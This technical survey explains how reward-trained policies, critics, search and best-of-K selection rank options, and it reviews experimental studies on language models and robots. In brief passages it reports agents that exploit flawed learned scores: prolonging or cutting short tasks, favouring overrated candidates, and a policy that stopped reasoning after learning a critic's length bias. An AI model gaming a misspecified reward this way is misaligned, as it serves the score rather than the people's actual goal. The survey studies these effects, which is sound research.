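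π(A) / π(C) = (ref(A) / ref(C)) × (share preferring A / share preferring C)^(1/β)

With β = 5, the near-unanimous preference multiplies the reference ratio by only about 4, from 0.12 to 0.48, so C is still twice as likely as A. Chen and colleagues therefore test separately whether the preferred answer has the higher probability and whether it has the higher log-ratio. The policy in the table passes the first test on only one of the three pairs and the second on all three. Chen and colleagues consider the first test more important in practice because people use answers sampled from the policy's probabilities. They also found that trained models fell well short of even this imperfect ideal.

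### What changes as the penalty weakens

An option X overtakes an option Y with a lower reward when the difference in reward exceeds β × log(ref(Y) / ref(X)). For A and C at β = 5, the difference would have to exceed 10.7, but it is only 7. Lowering β makes the reference policy's order easier to overturn:

| β | A | B | C | Order by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.61 | C, A, B |
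| 3 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.18 | A, C, B |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000007 | A, B, C |

A overtakes C when β falls below 3.27, and B overtakes C when it falls below 1.77. Below that second value, the policy's choices agree with the reward on all three pairs. But lowering β further makes the order of B and C hard to observe. At β = 0.1, the policy would pick B about once in a billion choices, too rarely for an observer to learn whether B ranked above C. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that every other option's probability relative to the best one goes to zero as β does. With no penalty, always picking A is optimal, and B and C both have probability zero, so their order is lost.

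The reference policy limits the outcome even when the penalty is very weak. The formula multiplies the reference probability, so an option that starts at zero stays there. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out, the trained policy's reward is limited to the highest reward among the options that the reference policy can produce. If two options have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy for every β above zero, so the trained policy could pick one 99 times as often as the other if the reference policy did.

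GRPO leads to a different optimum. *DeepSeekMath* penalizes an estimate of KL(π, ref), but Vojnovic and Yun show that, once training has settled, the estimate's gradient is essentially that of the reverse divergence, KL(ref, π). They say it is unclear whether this was intended. AlphaZero's search has a penalty in the same direction, so GRPO's optimum has the same form as the search's visit shares, with advantages in place of Q values. In the running example with large groups, B therefore stays at most about a fifth as likely as C, however weak the penalty. Ranking the three options by the ratio of trained to reference probability still gives the right order, but the ratio's logarithm no longer gives the differences in reward. Vojnovic and Yun find that the exponential formula would hold again if GRPO used the ordinary KL penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation.

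### From single actions to whole trajectories

The constant β log Z is the same for all the options in one state, but it differs between states. Subtracting 100 from the reward of every option in a state would lower β log Z by 100 and leave the best policy unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the log-ratios in the table whether that state is a good one to be in.

Comparisons between longer courses of action are possible in some settings. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing an answer as a series of steps. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is certain, since it is just the old text with the token added. Under the best penalised policy, each step satisfies

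β × log(π(a | s) / ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

V is the value of a state, counting future penalties as well as rewards, and s′ is the next state. When we sum the log-ratios along a trajectory, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The final value is zero, so β times the sum of the log-ratios equals the sum of the rewards minus the value of the starting state.

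In the earlier example, going right gives 4 and the fork on the left leads to 10 or 0. Suppose the reference policy goes left half the time and, at the fork, takes the branch to 10 one time in five. With β = 5 and no discounting, the value is 4.12 at the fork and 4.06 at the start.

| Trajectory | Trained probability | Sum of log-ratios × 5 | After adding 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good branch | 0.33 | 5.94 | 10 |
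| Right | 0.49 | −0.06 | 4 |
| Left, bad branch | 0.18 | −4.06 | 0 |

Going right is the most common trajectory, but the summed log-ratios rank all three by return, with the correct differences. This method cannot compare trajectories that begin in different states, because their constants differ. It also fails if chance affects the next state. The action's log-ratio then reflects the average value of the possible next states, but the trajectory passes through only one of them, so the values no longer cancel exactly.

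Rafailov and colleagues use this result to explain *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats the log-ratio times β as the reward and adjusts the policy until that reward fits people's preferences. To see how a model trained this way scores individual tokens, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens for these two errors, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This single example shows that a policy can locate such errors, but not how reliably.

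### Many rewards, one policy

Recovering the reward in these examples takes both the trained policy and the reference policy. Suppose another policy started with equal probabilities for A, B and C, and was trained with β = 5 on rewards of 6.3 for A, 0.8 for B and 10 for C. Its final probabilities would also be 0.29, 0.10 and 0.61, even though its reward ranked C first and the first policy's reward ranked C last.

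Even with the reference policy known, many rewards fit. *Potential-based shaping* takes any function Φ that gives each state a number and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the fork example, setting Φ to 100 at the fork and 0 elsewhere adds 100 for going left and subtracts 100 for leaving the fork. Going left now looks far better than going right by immediate reward, but every complete trajectory has the same total as before, so the best policy is the same too.

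Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model's logits are the optimal action-value function for some reward in this token-by-token setting. Even an untrained policy is therefore optimal for some reward, so finding such a reward is not evidence that a policy inherited anything from the training reward. To show that it did, one must show that the two rewards agree, apart from differences that no policy could reveal.

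People's judgements can create a similar ambiguity before policy training begins. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people comparing two stretches of behaviour often judge how good the decisions were. The usual assumption is that they favour the stretch with the higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, two short paths each earn −2, but one heads straight for the goal while the other wastes moves. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

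If people judge in this way, a model fitted to their comparisons learns the *optimal advantage*, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The best action in each state scores zero. In the running example, A, B and C would score 0, −2 and −7. If another state offers D, with a reward of 1, and E, with a reward of 0, they would score 0 and −1. C has a higher reward than D but scores much lower because its alternatives are better.

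An agent can use these scores as rewards and still act optimally. Knox and colleagues prove that if the highest reward in every state is zero, then no state offers a better future than any other, and the best policy is to take the highest-scoring action each time. This gives the same optimal policies as the original reward. However, the scores contain no comparison between states. If a new door let the agent choose between entering the state with A and the state with D, the first would be better by 10 to 1 under the original rewards, but the advantages would be zero either way.

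In practice, the learned scores contain errors, so the best score in a state may be slightly above or below zero. Comparing stretches of equal length cannot correct a constant error, because adding the same amount to every step does not change the difference between their totals. An agent that treats these scores as rewards can then gain by repeating a loop with a positive total, or by ending the task early if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in 90 small grid worlds, comparing such agents with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 trials, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Mistaking the scores for rewards can therefore make an agent tend to prolong its task or end it early, even if nobody's preferences favored doing so.

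### Why actual training stops short of the optimum

In the exponential formula, the policy's probabilities reflect the reward of every option, but training only uses the rewards of the options it samples. If the running example also had an option D, with a reward of 20 and a reference probability of 0.0001, the best policy at β = 1 would pick D about 95% of the time. But a training run that drew 1,000 options from the starting policy would have about a 90% chance of never trying D. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best penalised policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, but a nonzero probability may still be too small for training to find the action.

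Training can also settle on one option too early. Suppose the first batches contain B several times and A never. B beats the average, so the updates make it more common, which takes probability away from A and makes A even less likely to be sampled. Even if training does find A, the policy can still rank the remaining options wrongly. As A becomes common, the average reward rises above 8 and B's advantage turns negative. Without a penalty, the updates then push down both B and C. These updates weaken as the policy samples B and C less, so B does not necessarily finish above C.

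*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising expected return. It argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure to narrow, and that developers have to tune it carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which the penalty fails to preserve variety. The reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy's network can't represent the ideal distribution over valid answers. If β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety, so the best policy the network can represent may produce only a few valid answers. Two valid answers could then have very different probabilities despite earning the same reward. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

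The networks' limited capacity has other effects. In the running example, each option has its own logit, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an update in one state can change the probabilities in another. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when a network can't represent the function it is supposed to learn. If the reward model is accurate but the policy is too limited, training with the reward model can still find the best policy that the network can represent, whereas DPO may miss it. If the reward model is the weaker of the two, even perfect optimisation would give the policy the reward model's ordering, including any pairs in the wrong order. This is a realistic concern, since one well-known language model with 175 billion weights learned from a reward model with 6 billion.

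## Which agents consult a scorer after training, and how to test it

MuZero scores possible futures before every move, while a policy trained with PPO can act without any scorer. Many agents fall between the two, and developers can attach a scorer to a finished policy without changing the policy.

### Q-learning and Dreamer

Q-learning is a value-based method that keeps a scorer as its only decision rule. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, DQN, which plays Atari games. At each step, DQN's network takes the last four screen images as input and outputs one number for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except when it occasionally acts at random. It compares the scores of all the available actions every time it chooses, but it isn't a planning agent because it doesn't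 predict what will happen next. In the running example, a well-trained DQN would output 10, 8 and 3 and pick A.

Dreamer, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learns a model of the environment but does not plan with it. During training, the policy learns from trajectories of about 15 steps imagined with the model, and a critic estimates the return beyond the last step. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it uses the model only to encode its observations as a hidden state, and the policy samples an action based on that state. It does not imagine futures or consult the critic, so any ordering in its choices must come from the policy's probabilities.

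Agents built from the same learned parts can differ in whether they consult a scorer after training. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot's policy, world model and critic together, then improves the robot's behaviour by one of two methods. The first runs PPO on imagined trajectories, which changes the policy, and raised its success rate on eight simulated tasks from 65.5% to 67.8%. The robot then acts without a scorer. The second method leaves the policy unchanged and has a critic choose each movement from several that the policy proposes, so the robot consults a scorer every time it moves.

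### Best-of-K selection

The second method is an example of *best-of-K selection*. The agent samples K candidates from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score from a scorer. For a language model, the candidates are usually whole answers and the scorer is a reward model.

Suppose the candidates come from the starting policy in the running example and the scorer assigns them their true rewards. The agent picks A if at least one of the K samples is A, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᴷ. It picks C only if every sample is C, which has probability 0.85ᴷ.

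| K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A becomes the most common choice at K = 6, and B overtakes C at K = 13. From then on, the order of the options by how often the agent chooses them matches the scorer's full ranking, which MuZero's visit counts never did in this example. Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing 10, 8 and 3 with 3, 2 and 1 would change nothing here, but it would change the outcome of a search or of training with a penalty. A larger K also gives the agent more chances to find a candidate that the scorer overrates.

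Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, tried using a critic to select movements on a physical robot. Their policy, RLDX-1, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. For difficult tasks, they improved it over three rounds of reinforcement learning, using a critic's advantage estimates to train the policy, which then acts without that critic. In a separate test, they trained a different critic, which chose among eight sampled movement sequences as the robot twisted a light bulb.

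With the policy from the first round, selection cut the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9. With the policies from the second and third rounds, it added 2.3 and 2.2 attempts. The first policy did no better with 32 samples than with eight, needing 5.7 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that selection helps a policy that has not yet converged by making it explore, but disturbs a converged policy. It is hard to say how much the scorer itself contributed, because they made the sampling noisier than usual to get varied candidates and built the critic on the first policy's network, so it may have scored the later policies' movements less accurately.

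### Scoring each token or movement

An agent can also consult a scorer before an answer or a movement is complete. PPO trains a critic that estimates the return from unfinished text, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, keep it to guide a search like MuZero's. For each token, the search follows likely continuations a few steps ahead, scores them with the critic and picks a token based on how often it visited each one. In one test, the goal is a positive ending to "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...". The policy's most likely next token is "bad", but after the search it is "person".

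Liu and colleagues had to change how the search treats untried tokens. With the large values that PPO's critic can produce, MuZero's starting value of 0 made the search stick to the first tokens it tried. They instead start each untried token at the value of the text so far. In the running example, this change would reduce the number of simulations before B's first visit from about 260 to about 100.

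The search raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment by 34 percentage points for positive texts and 26 for negative ones, compared with sampling from the same policy. Using the critic to choose the best of 50 complete texts brought little or no improvement. Both methods had the same policy and critic, so the difference came from which options they compared. PPO's rewards in these experiments include the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the critic learned to predict the penalised return, and its ordering of texts can differ from the reward model's.

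*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) trains value models specifically to guide generation and applies them at every token to two small language models. These value models outperformed the other value signals the paper tested. One of the two training methods tended to give all tokens nearly equal values, especially later in the text, and such small differences offer little guidance.

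For robot movements, which vary continuously, a critic can indicate which small change to an action would raise its value fastest. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use this with a policy that starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. The policy learned by imitating recorded behaviour and never trained on a reward. Their method aims for the best penalised policy from the previous section, with Q in place of the reward. Taking logarithms of that formula and differentiating gives

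∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ log ref(a | s) + ∇Q(s, a)/β

so at each refinement step the method adds a push in the direction that raises Q. The critic has only seen finished actions, and its gradient at a half-refined one can be misleading. The method therefore estimates the finished action with one large step and takes the gradient there. Zhou and colleagues report that it beats earlier methods of this kind and is competitive with the best methods that train the policy on rewards.

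An agent that consults a scorer in this way may not follow it. With β = 5, the agent in the running example would still pick C most often, as the trained policy did, but developers could replace Q or lower β without retraining.

Similar methods exist for language models. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small module that computes the gradient of a learned score at every token and uses it to correct the model through a few extra tokens that the model reads. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) gets its scores from a probe, a small function that estimates an action's value from the model's internal activity. Steering three language models by these estimates changed their actions and improved their results in a grid world and a simulated online shop, although the probe ranked only about 80% of pairs correctly in the shop.

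### What developers usually deploy

These methods add to the usual practice, which seems to be deploying the policy alone. In 2023, Liu, Cohen and colleagues wrote that most researchers and engineers did this after PPO training, and that they often didn't save or release the critic. GRPO doesn't train a critic, so anyone who wants to guide a model trained that way has to train a value model separately, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* does. This describes published methods, but a company could sample several answers and show only the one its reward model scores highest, and users would have no way of knowing.

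In robotics, Kim and colleagues call imitating demonstrations common practice for real-world deployment, and they use it without reinforcement learning in almost all their own experiments. Zhou and colleagues say the predominant approach for policies that learn from fixed data with rewards is to maximise reward in training and then sample directly from the policy. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy for long tasks using a weighted sum of estimates of how well the policy will do on each subgoal. The deployed policy takes only the current state as input, so changing the weights after training would not affect it.

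| Agent | Scorer used in training | Scorer used at deployment | Options it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward and value functions | The same | Lines of play reached by the search |
| DQN | Action-value function | The same | Every action in the current state |
| Dreamer | Critic and reward predictor | None | None |
| Language model trained with PPO | Reward model and critic | None | None |
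| The same model with value-guided search | Reward model and critic | Critic | Likely next tokens and their continuations |
| RLDX-1 after reinforcement learning | Critic | None | None |
| RLDX-1 with best-of-8 selection | Critic | A second critic | Eight movement sequences |
| DexWAC after PPO | Critic and reward predictor | None | None |
| DexWAC with best-of-K selection | None for the policy | Critic | K movement sequences |
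| Imitation policy with gradient guidance | None for the policy | Critic | Small changes to one action |

### Changing the reward without retraining

The table relies on knowing how each agent works. We can also use the earlier test, in which we change the scorer or the reward without retraining the agent and observe its next choice. Suppose A's reward in the running example falls from 10 to 2, which makes B the best option. A planner that receives the new reward function switches to B. The policy trained with β = 1 still picks A 93% of the time, and its average reward drops from 9.8 to 2.4.

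DQN shows why the test needs two versions. If only the reward changes, DQN keeps picking A, because its stored value for A is still 10. If we edit that stored value to 2, it switches to B at once. Changing the reward and giving the agent the new reward therefore also tests whether the agent computes its scores from the reward when it chooses, which editing the scores does not test.

An agent can consult its scorer and still respond only partly to new rewards. Suppose the β = 1 policy proposes eight candidates and a scorer with the new rewards chooses between them. The agent picks B 41% of the time, up from 6% without selection, but it still picks A 56% of the time, because often all eight candidates are A. The test should therefore measure changes in how often the agent picks each option, which may take many trials.

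Psychologists developed a version of the test for animals, called *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats the food away from the lever, and let the rat press the lever again. They deliver no food at this stage, so the rat cannot learn from pressing the lever that the food is now worse. A rat that chooses by considering the outcome should press less.

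In these experiments, moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, but rats trained extensively on a simple task often keep pressing. To explain this, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (2005) that the brain has one system that searches through possible outcomes and another that stores values, and that the more certain system controls behaviour. On this account, long training makes the stored values more certain, so the amount of practice determines which system's ordering the animal follows, even though its brain contains both systems throughout.

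### Successor representations

Some agents can adjust to new rewards without searching through possible futures. A *successor representation* stores the discounted number of visits the agent expects to make to each later state if it keeps following its current policy. To value a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each later state by the reward there and adds up the results. Saxena and colleagues describe this as separating the predictive part of a value from the part that depends on rewards.

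In the earlier fork example, going right gives 4 and the branches on the left give 10 and 0. Suppose the agent's policy always takes the branch that gives 10 after going left. The agent then expects one visit to that branch and none to the other, so going left is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. If that branch's reward falls to 2, the value of going left immediately becomes 2, and the agent goes right instead.

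A change in the environment's transitions has no such effect. Suppose the rewards stay the same, but going left now leads to the 4 and going right leads to the fork. The agent still expects to visit the same states as before, so it goes left until new experience corrects that expectation. A planner with an updated model would go right.

This agent also chooses wrongly after some changes in reward. If the good branch falls to 2 and the other rises to 12, the agent values going left at 2, because its old policy never visited the other branch. It goes right for 4, whereas a planner would go left for 12.

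Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested people for this pattern in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Participants learned two sequences of states that ended in different rewards. The experimenters then swapped either the final rewards or the links leading to them, and showed participants only the later part of each sequence. Either change made the previously worse starting state the better one. People adjusted to both changes, but more to the change in rewards. Stored values alone would predict no adjustment, and full planning would predict equal adjustment to both, so the result suggests a mixture of successor representations and planning.

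### Frozen robot policies with new goals

In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) changed the goals of simulated walking, running and hopping robots after training. Each goal gives different weights to forward speed, energy use and staying upright. The policy's actions shifted by 0.0000 between goals in all four environments. The setup guarantees this, because the policy does not take the goal as an input. The policy learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show how reward training affects a policy. However, a reward-trained policy with the same inputs would also not change its actions when the goal changed.

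To make the robots respond, Hossain and colleagues trained a second policy that does take the goal as an input, and combined the two:

combined(a) ∝ frozen(a)^α × second(a)^(1−α)

With α = 1 the frozen policy acts alone, and lower values give the second policy more influence. In the running example, suppose the second policy picks B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each. If the second policy and the β = 1 policy are combined equally, B has a probability of 0.50 and A has 0.46. An action that the frozen policy never takes still has probability zero, as it would under a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

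The combined policies' actions changed with the goal, but their returns often didn't improve. The best combination for each of 12 pairs of environment and goal, chosen after seeing the results, beat the frozen policy in four pairs, roughly tied in five and did worse in three. All three failures were on goals that mainly rewarded speed. The losses were 291, 878 and 2,030 points, while the largest gain on any pair was 144. With α fixed at 0.5, the combined policy had a higher average return than the frozen one in only two of the 12 pairs.

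Consulting a scorer gave mixed results too. One version moved each action in the direction a critic rated better for the new goal. It beat the frozen policy in three pairs and fell more than 100 points short in seven, often because the robot ended the episode early. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the critic moved the robots towards actions unlike those in its training data, where its estimates were unreliable. Another version used successor features, a form of successor representation that predicts quantities such as future speed and energy use. It scored 16 candidate actions by the new goal's weights and took the one with the highest score. It won in two pairs, tied in four and lost in six. Both versions used the new goal to choose actions, so a poor return after a change of goal is not evidence that an agent ignores its scorer.

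A higher return can also mislead, because the scorer may have raised it without changing the agent's next action. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) run a frozen policy several times from the same point in a simulator and keep the continuation that scores best as the one that happened. In the survival game Craftax, choosing between seven continuations of 20 steps raised the return by 12.8%. Most of the gain came from keeping luckier outcomes of the same action. With the stronger of their two policies, all seven continuations began with the same action 84.9% of the time, so in those cases the scorer's choice did not affect the next action.

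An agent can change its next action without consulting a scorer. The second policy in Hossain and colleagues' experiment consults no scorer, but it responds to a new goal because the goal is one of its inputs. A language model might likewise switch to B if it is told in its prompt that the reward for A is now 2. To show that an agent consults a scorer, the experimenter has to change the scorer's numbers while keeping all of the policy's inputs the same.

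## Evidence on whether policies rank options as their reward does

A perfectly trained policy's log-ratios would rank options as the reward does, and so would its probabilities if the penalty were weak enough. Real training samples only some of the options and stops short of the optimum, so we need experiments to measure how much of the ordering a policy learns. Some experiments compare a policy's probabilities with human judgements. Others compare the policy with a value function trained on the same rewards, and check whether the agent does better when it uses the value function to choose.

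### Ranking accuracy in language models

Researchers measure a language model's ranking accuracy by taking pairs of answers that people have compared and checking how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured this for several models that developers had trained on human preferences, using samples of 1,000 examples from public datasets. Most of the models scored below 60%. On one dataset, a model got credit only if it put four answers in exactly the right order. Random guessing would do this one time in 24, so a low score there is weaker evidence of poor ranking than a low score on pairs.

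Chen and colleagues also calculated what four of the models would have scored if training had reached the optimum. This depends on the strength of the penalty, β, so the table gives the median over a range of strengths:

| Model | Actual accuracy | Ideal accuracy | Actual, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
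| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Answer length is a likely explanation for the scores of around 40%, which are below the 50% expected by chance. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer has a probability of about one in a thousand and a 20-token answer about one in a million. People usually prefer the longer of two answers, so a model can get a pair wrong just because the preferred answer is longer.

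Adjusting for length raises the scores to 53% or 54%, still close to guessing. Nobody has a clear way to sample answers according to the adjusted ranking, so the ranking doesn't describe what the model would write.

Ranking accuracy also compares exact wordings, and most answers can be worded in many ways. Suppose the better option, A, has 1,000 equally likely wordings and option C has one. A policy that picks A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time gives each wording of A a probability of 0.0009, so it ranks C above each of them. A policy can therefore have low ranking accuracy and still nearly always give the better kind of answer. Chen and colleagues use the measure because many training methods aim to improve it, but they don't recommend it as a test of a model's quality.

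Comparing log-ratios instead removes much of the effect of length, because a longer answer has a lower probability under both the trained policy and the reference policy. Benchmarks for reward models use log-ratios to test models trained with DPO. But as the running example showed, a policy can rank every pair correctly by log-ratio and still misrank some by probability.

DPO can make a lot of progress by its own measure without correcting such pairs. Its loss for a pair starts at log 2, or about 0.69, and falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly by probability only when the loss is no higher than

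log(1 + (ref(better) / ref(worse))^β)

With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that makes the worse answer 1,000 times as likely, the loss has to fall to 0.41 before the policy ranks the better answer higher. If the worse answer starts out 10²⁰ times as likely, the loss has to fall to 0.01. A gap that large would arise if the worse answer were 67 tokens shorter and each token had a probability of 0.5.

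Chen and colleagues trained three language models with DPO on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, training mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was overfitting.

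More training towards a correct ranking may not be desirable anyway. Chen and colleagues also measured the *win rate*, which is how often a judge (here another language model) prefers the model's answers to a baseline's. Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference policy, it kept getting better at ranking other people's answers but its win rate fell, perhaps because training was damaging abilities it had learned from text.

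These training runs all used one dataset, and the models are small and old by today's standards. Later work by Shi and colleagues on the weaknesses of DPO suggests that some of the shortfall may be specific to DPO, although the two models in the table without DPO in their names scored no better.

### Letting the critic choose

Human judgements are noisy, and the answers in a public dataset may be unlike anything the model would write. Comparing a policy with its own critic avoids both problems, because the critic learned from the same rewards and experience as the policy.

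Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, using ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The agent might have to find a plate, clean it at the sink and put it in a cabinet. It gets a reward of 1 if it finishes within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the critic's value for a state estimates the policy's chance of success from there. The policy and the critic both came from a language model with 4 billion weights. Gao and colleagues trained them with PPO, then froze both networks and tested them on 274 games.

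At each step the policy proposed four actions. The experimenters tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, used the critic to value the state it led to, and had the agent take the action with the highest value. They compared this with other ways of choosing:

| How the agent chose | Games won |
|---|---|
| One action sampled from the policy | 54.4% |
| Most common of the four actions | 56.9% |
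| An action that finished the task at once, otherwise the most common | 59.5% |
| Highest critic value for the *predicted* next state | 66.4% |
| Highest critic value for the *real* next state | 70.4% |

Selecting actions with the critic gave a win rate 13.5 percentage points higher than selecting them by majority vote, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Both methods chose from the policy's own proposals, so the policy was already producing better actions, but not often enough for the majority vote to select them.

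Part of this gain came from seeing the results before choosing. If the policy proposes opening a cabinet, the real next state shows what is inside, which the policy doesn't know beforehand. When the experimenters removed newly revealed objects from the critic's input, the agent won only 59.1% of games.

The test with predicted states is fairer because the agent tries nothing out in advance. A separate language model, trained on records of the game, predicts what each action would lead to. Its predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects. The agent's win rate was still 9.5 percentage points higher than with a majority vote. So the critic and the predictions together contained information the policy wasn't using about which actions were better.

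Gao and colleagues then trained the policy to choose the actions that the critic ranked highest. They had the policy play 500 new games and found 8,042 steps at which it proposed at least two different actions. At each of these steps, they labelled the action whose predicted result had the highest critic value. One round of PPO made the labelled actions more likely and the others less likely, without using any reward from the games. The policy's win rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, almost as high as that of the agent that used the critic and the predictions at every step. The same amount of training on majority-vote labels left the win rate at 56.9%, so the improvement came from the content of the critic's labels.

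The labels record which action the critic ranked first, but not how it ranked the rest or how large the differences were. If one of the four proposals has the label, it gets an advantage of +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. This can transfer the critic's top choice to the policy, but the second-best and worst actions get the same advantage.

The full method repeats this throughout training and also uses the predicted values to train the critic. With roughly the same amount of experience, it won 87.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO. In ScienceWorld, a harder set of science tasks, it won 52.9%, compared with 39.3% for PPO. With about 50% more experience than the new method, PPO won 83.1% of ALFWorld games, so in the easier environment the policy would eventually have picked up much of the missing information. In ScienceWorld, PPO won only 43.8% with 22% more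 experience. All of these results come from one small language model in two text environments where the same action always has the same effect.

### How accurately critics rank options

The critic improved the agent's choices a lot, although it ranked many pairs of actions wrongly. Gao and colleagues checked its rankings against outcomes by letting the policy finish the game three times after each candidate action. In the 195 pairs where one action succeeded more often than the other, the critic gave the more successful action the higher value only 57% of the time.

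This figure probably underestimates the critic, because three attempts are a noisy measure of an action's quality. Suppose one action has a true success rate of 60% and another 50%. With three attempts each, the worse action will often come out ahead, so even a perfect critic would agree with the observed order only about 63% of the time, excluding ties.

The critic did better when its two values were further apart. It was right on 53% of the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps, and on 71% of the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three attempts and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. With so few pairs, a critic that was right 70% of the time would do at least this well about one time in 12.

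A critic like this can still help a lot if a few decisions settle the outcome. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. It can select the air, which counts as non-living, but then it can't complete the task because air can't go in the box. Critics from three training runs valued the state after this mistake at 0.03 to 0.34, and the state after walking to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. The policy succeeded in none of 24 attempts after selecting the air and in 19 of 24 after walking to the hallway. An agent that avoids such mistakes can win many more games even if it chooses among the remaining actions almost at random.

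*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how well a critic ranks whole attempts at a math problem. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem, an early version of the critic gave the correct one the higher value 77% of the time, and 84% after more training. Always ranking the shorter attempt first would have been right 58% of the time.

The critic was much less useful early in an attempt. After 256 tokens, it predicted success well across different problems, largely by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. But its accuracy in ranking attempts at the same problem was close to chance, and reached 84% only after 4,096 tokens. A value function can therefore predict returns accurately but still rank options in the same state poorly. This may also be why the ALFWorld critic had trouble with single actions, most of which change the chance of success very little.

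The mathematics critic had a length bias as well. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower values. A policy trained on these raw values learned the bias, and Li and colleagues report that it stopped reasoning altogether. When they corrected for length and turned the values into a simple pass or fail, a policy trained on the result matched one trained on the true answers.

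### Turning a value function into a policy

How much of a value function's ordering reaches the policy also depends on the training method. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They trained a value function on the recordings and then used it to produce a policy, a step called *policy extraction*. Because the value function didn't depend on the policy, they could try several extraction methods on the same value function, and they did so in over 15,000 runs across eight simulated robot environments.

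*Weighted imitation* trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher advantages. *Gradient-based extraction* moves the policy's actions in the direction that raises their value, with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. *Best-of-K selection* samples K actions from a policy that imitates the recordings and picks the one with the highest value. Only this method still needs the value function after training.

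The table shows five of the 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. Scores are comparable only within a row:

| Task | Weighted imitation | Gradient-based | Best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
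| Robot arm working from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

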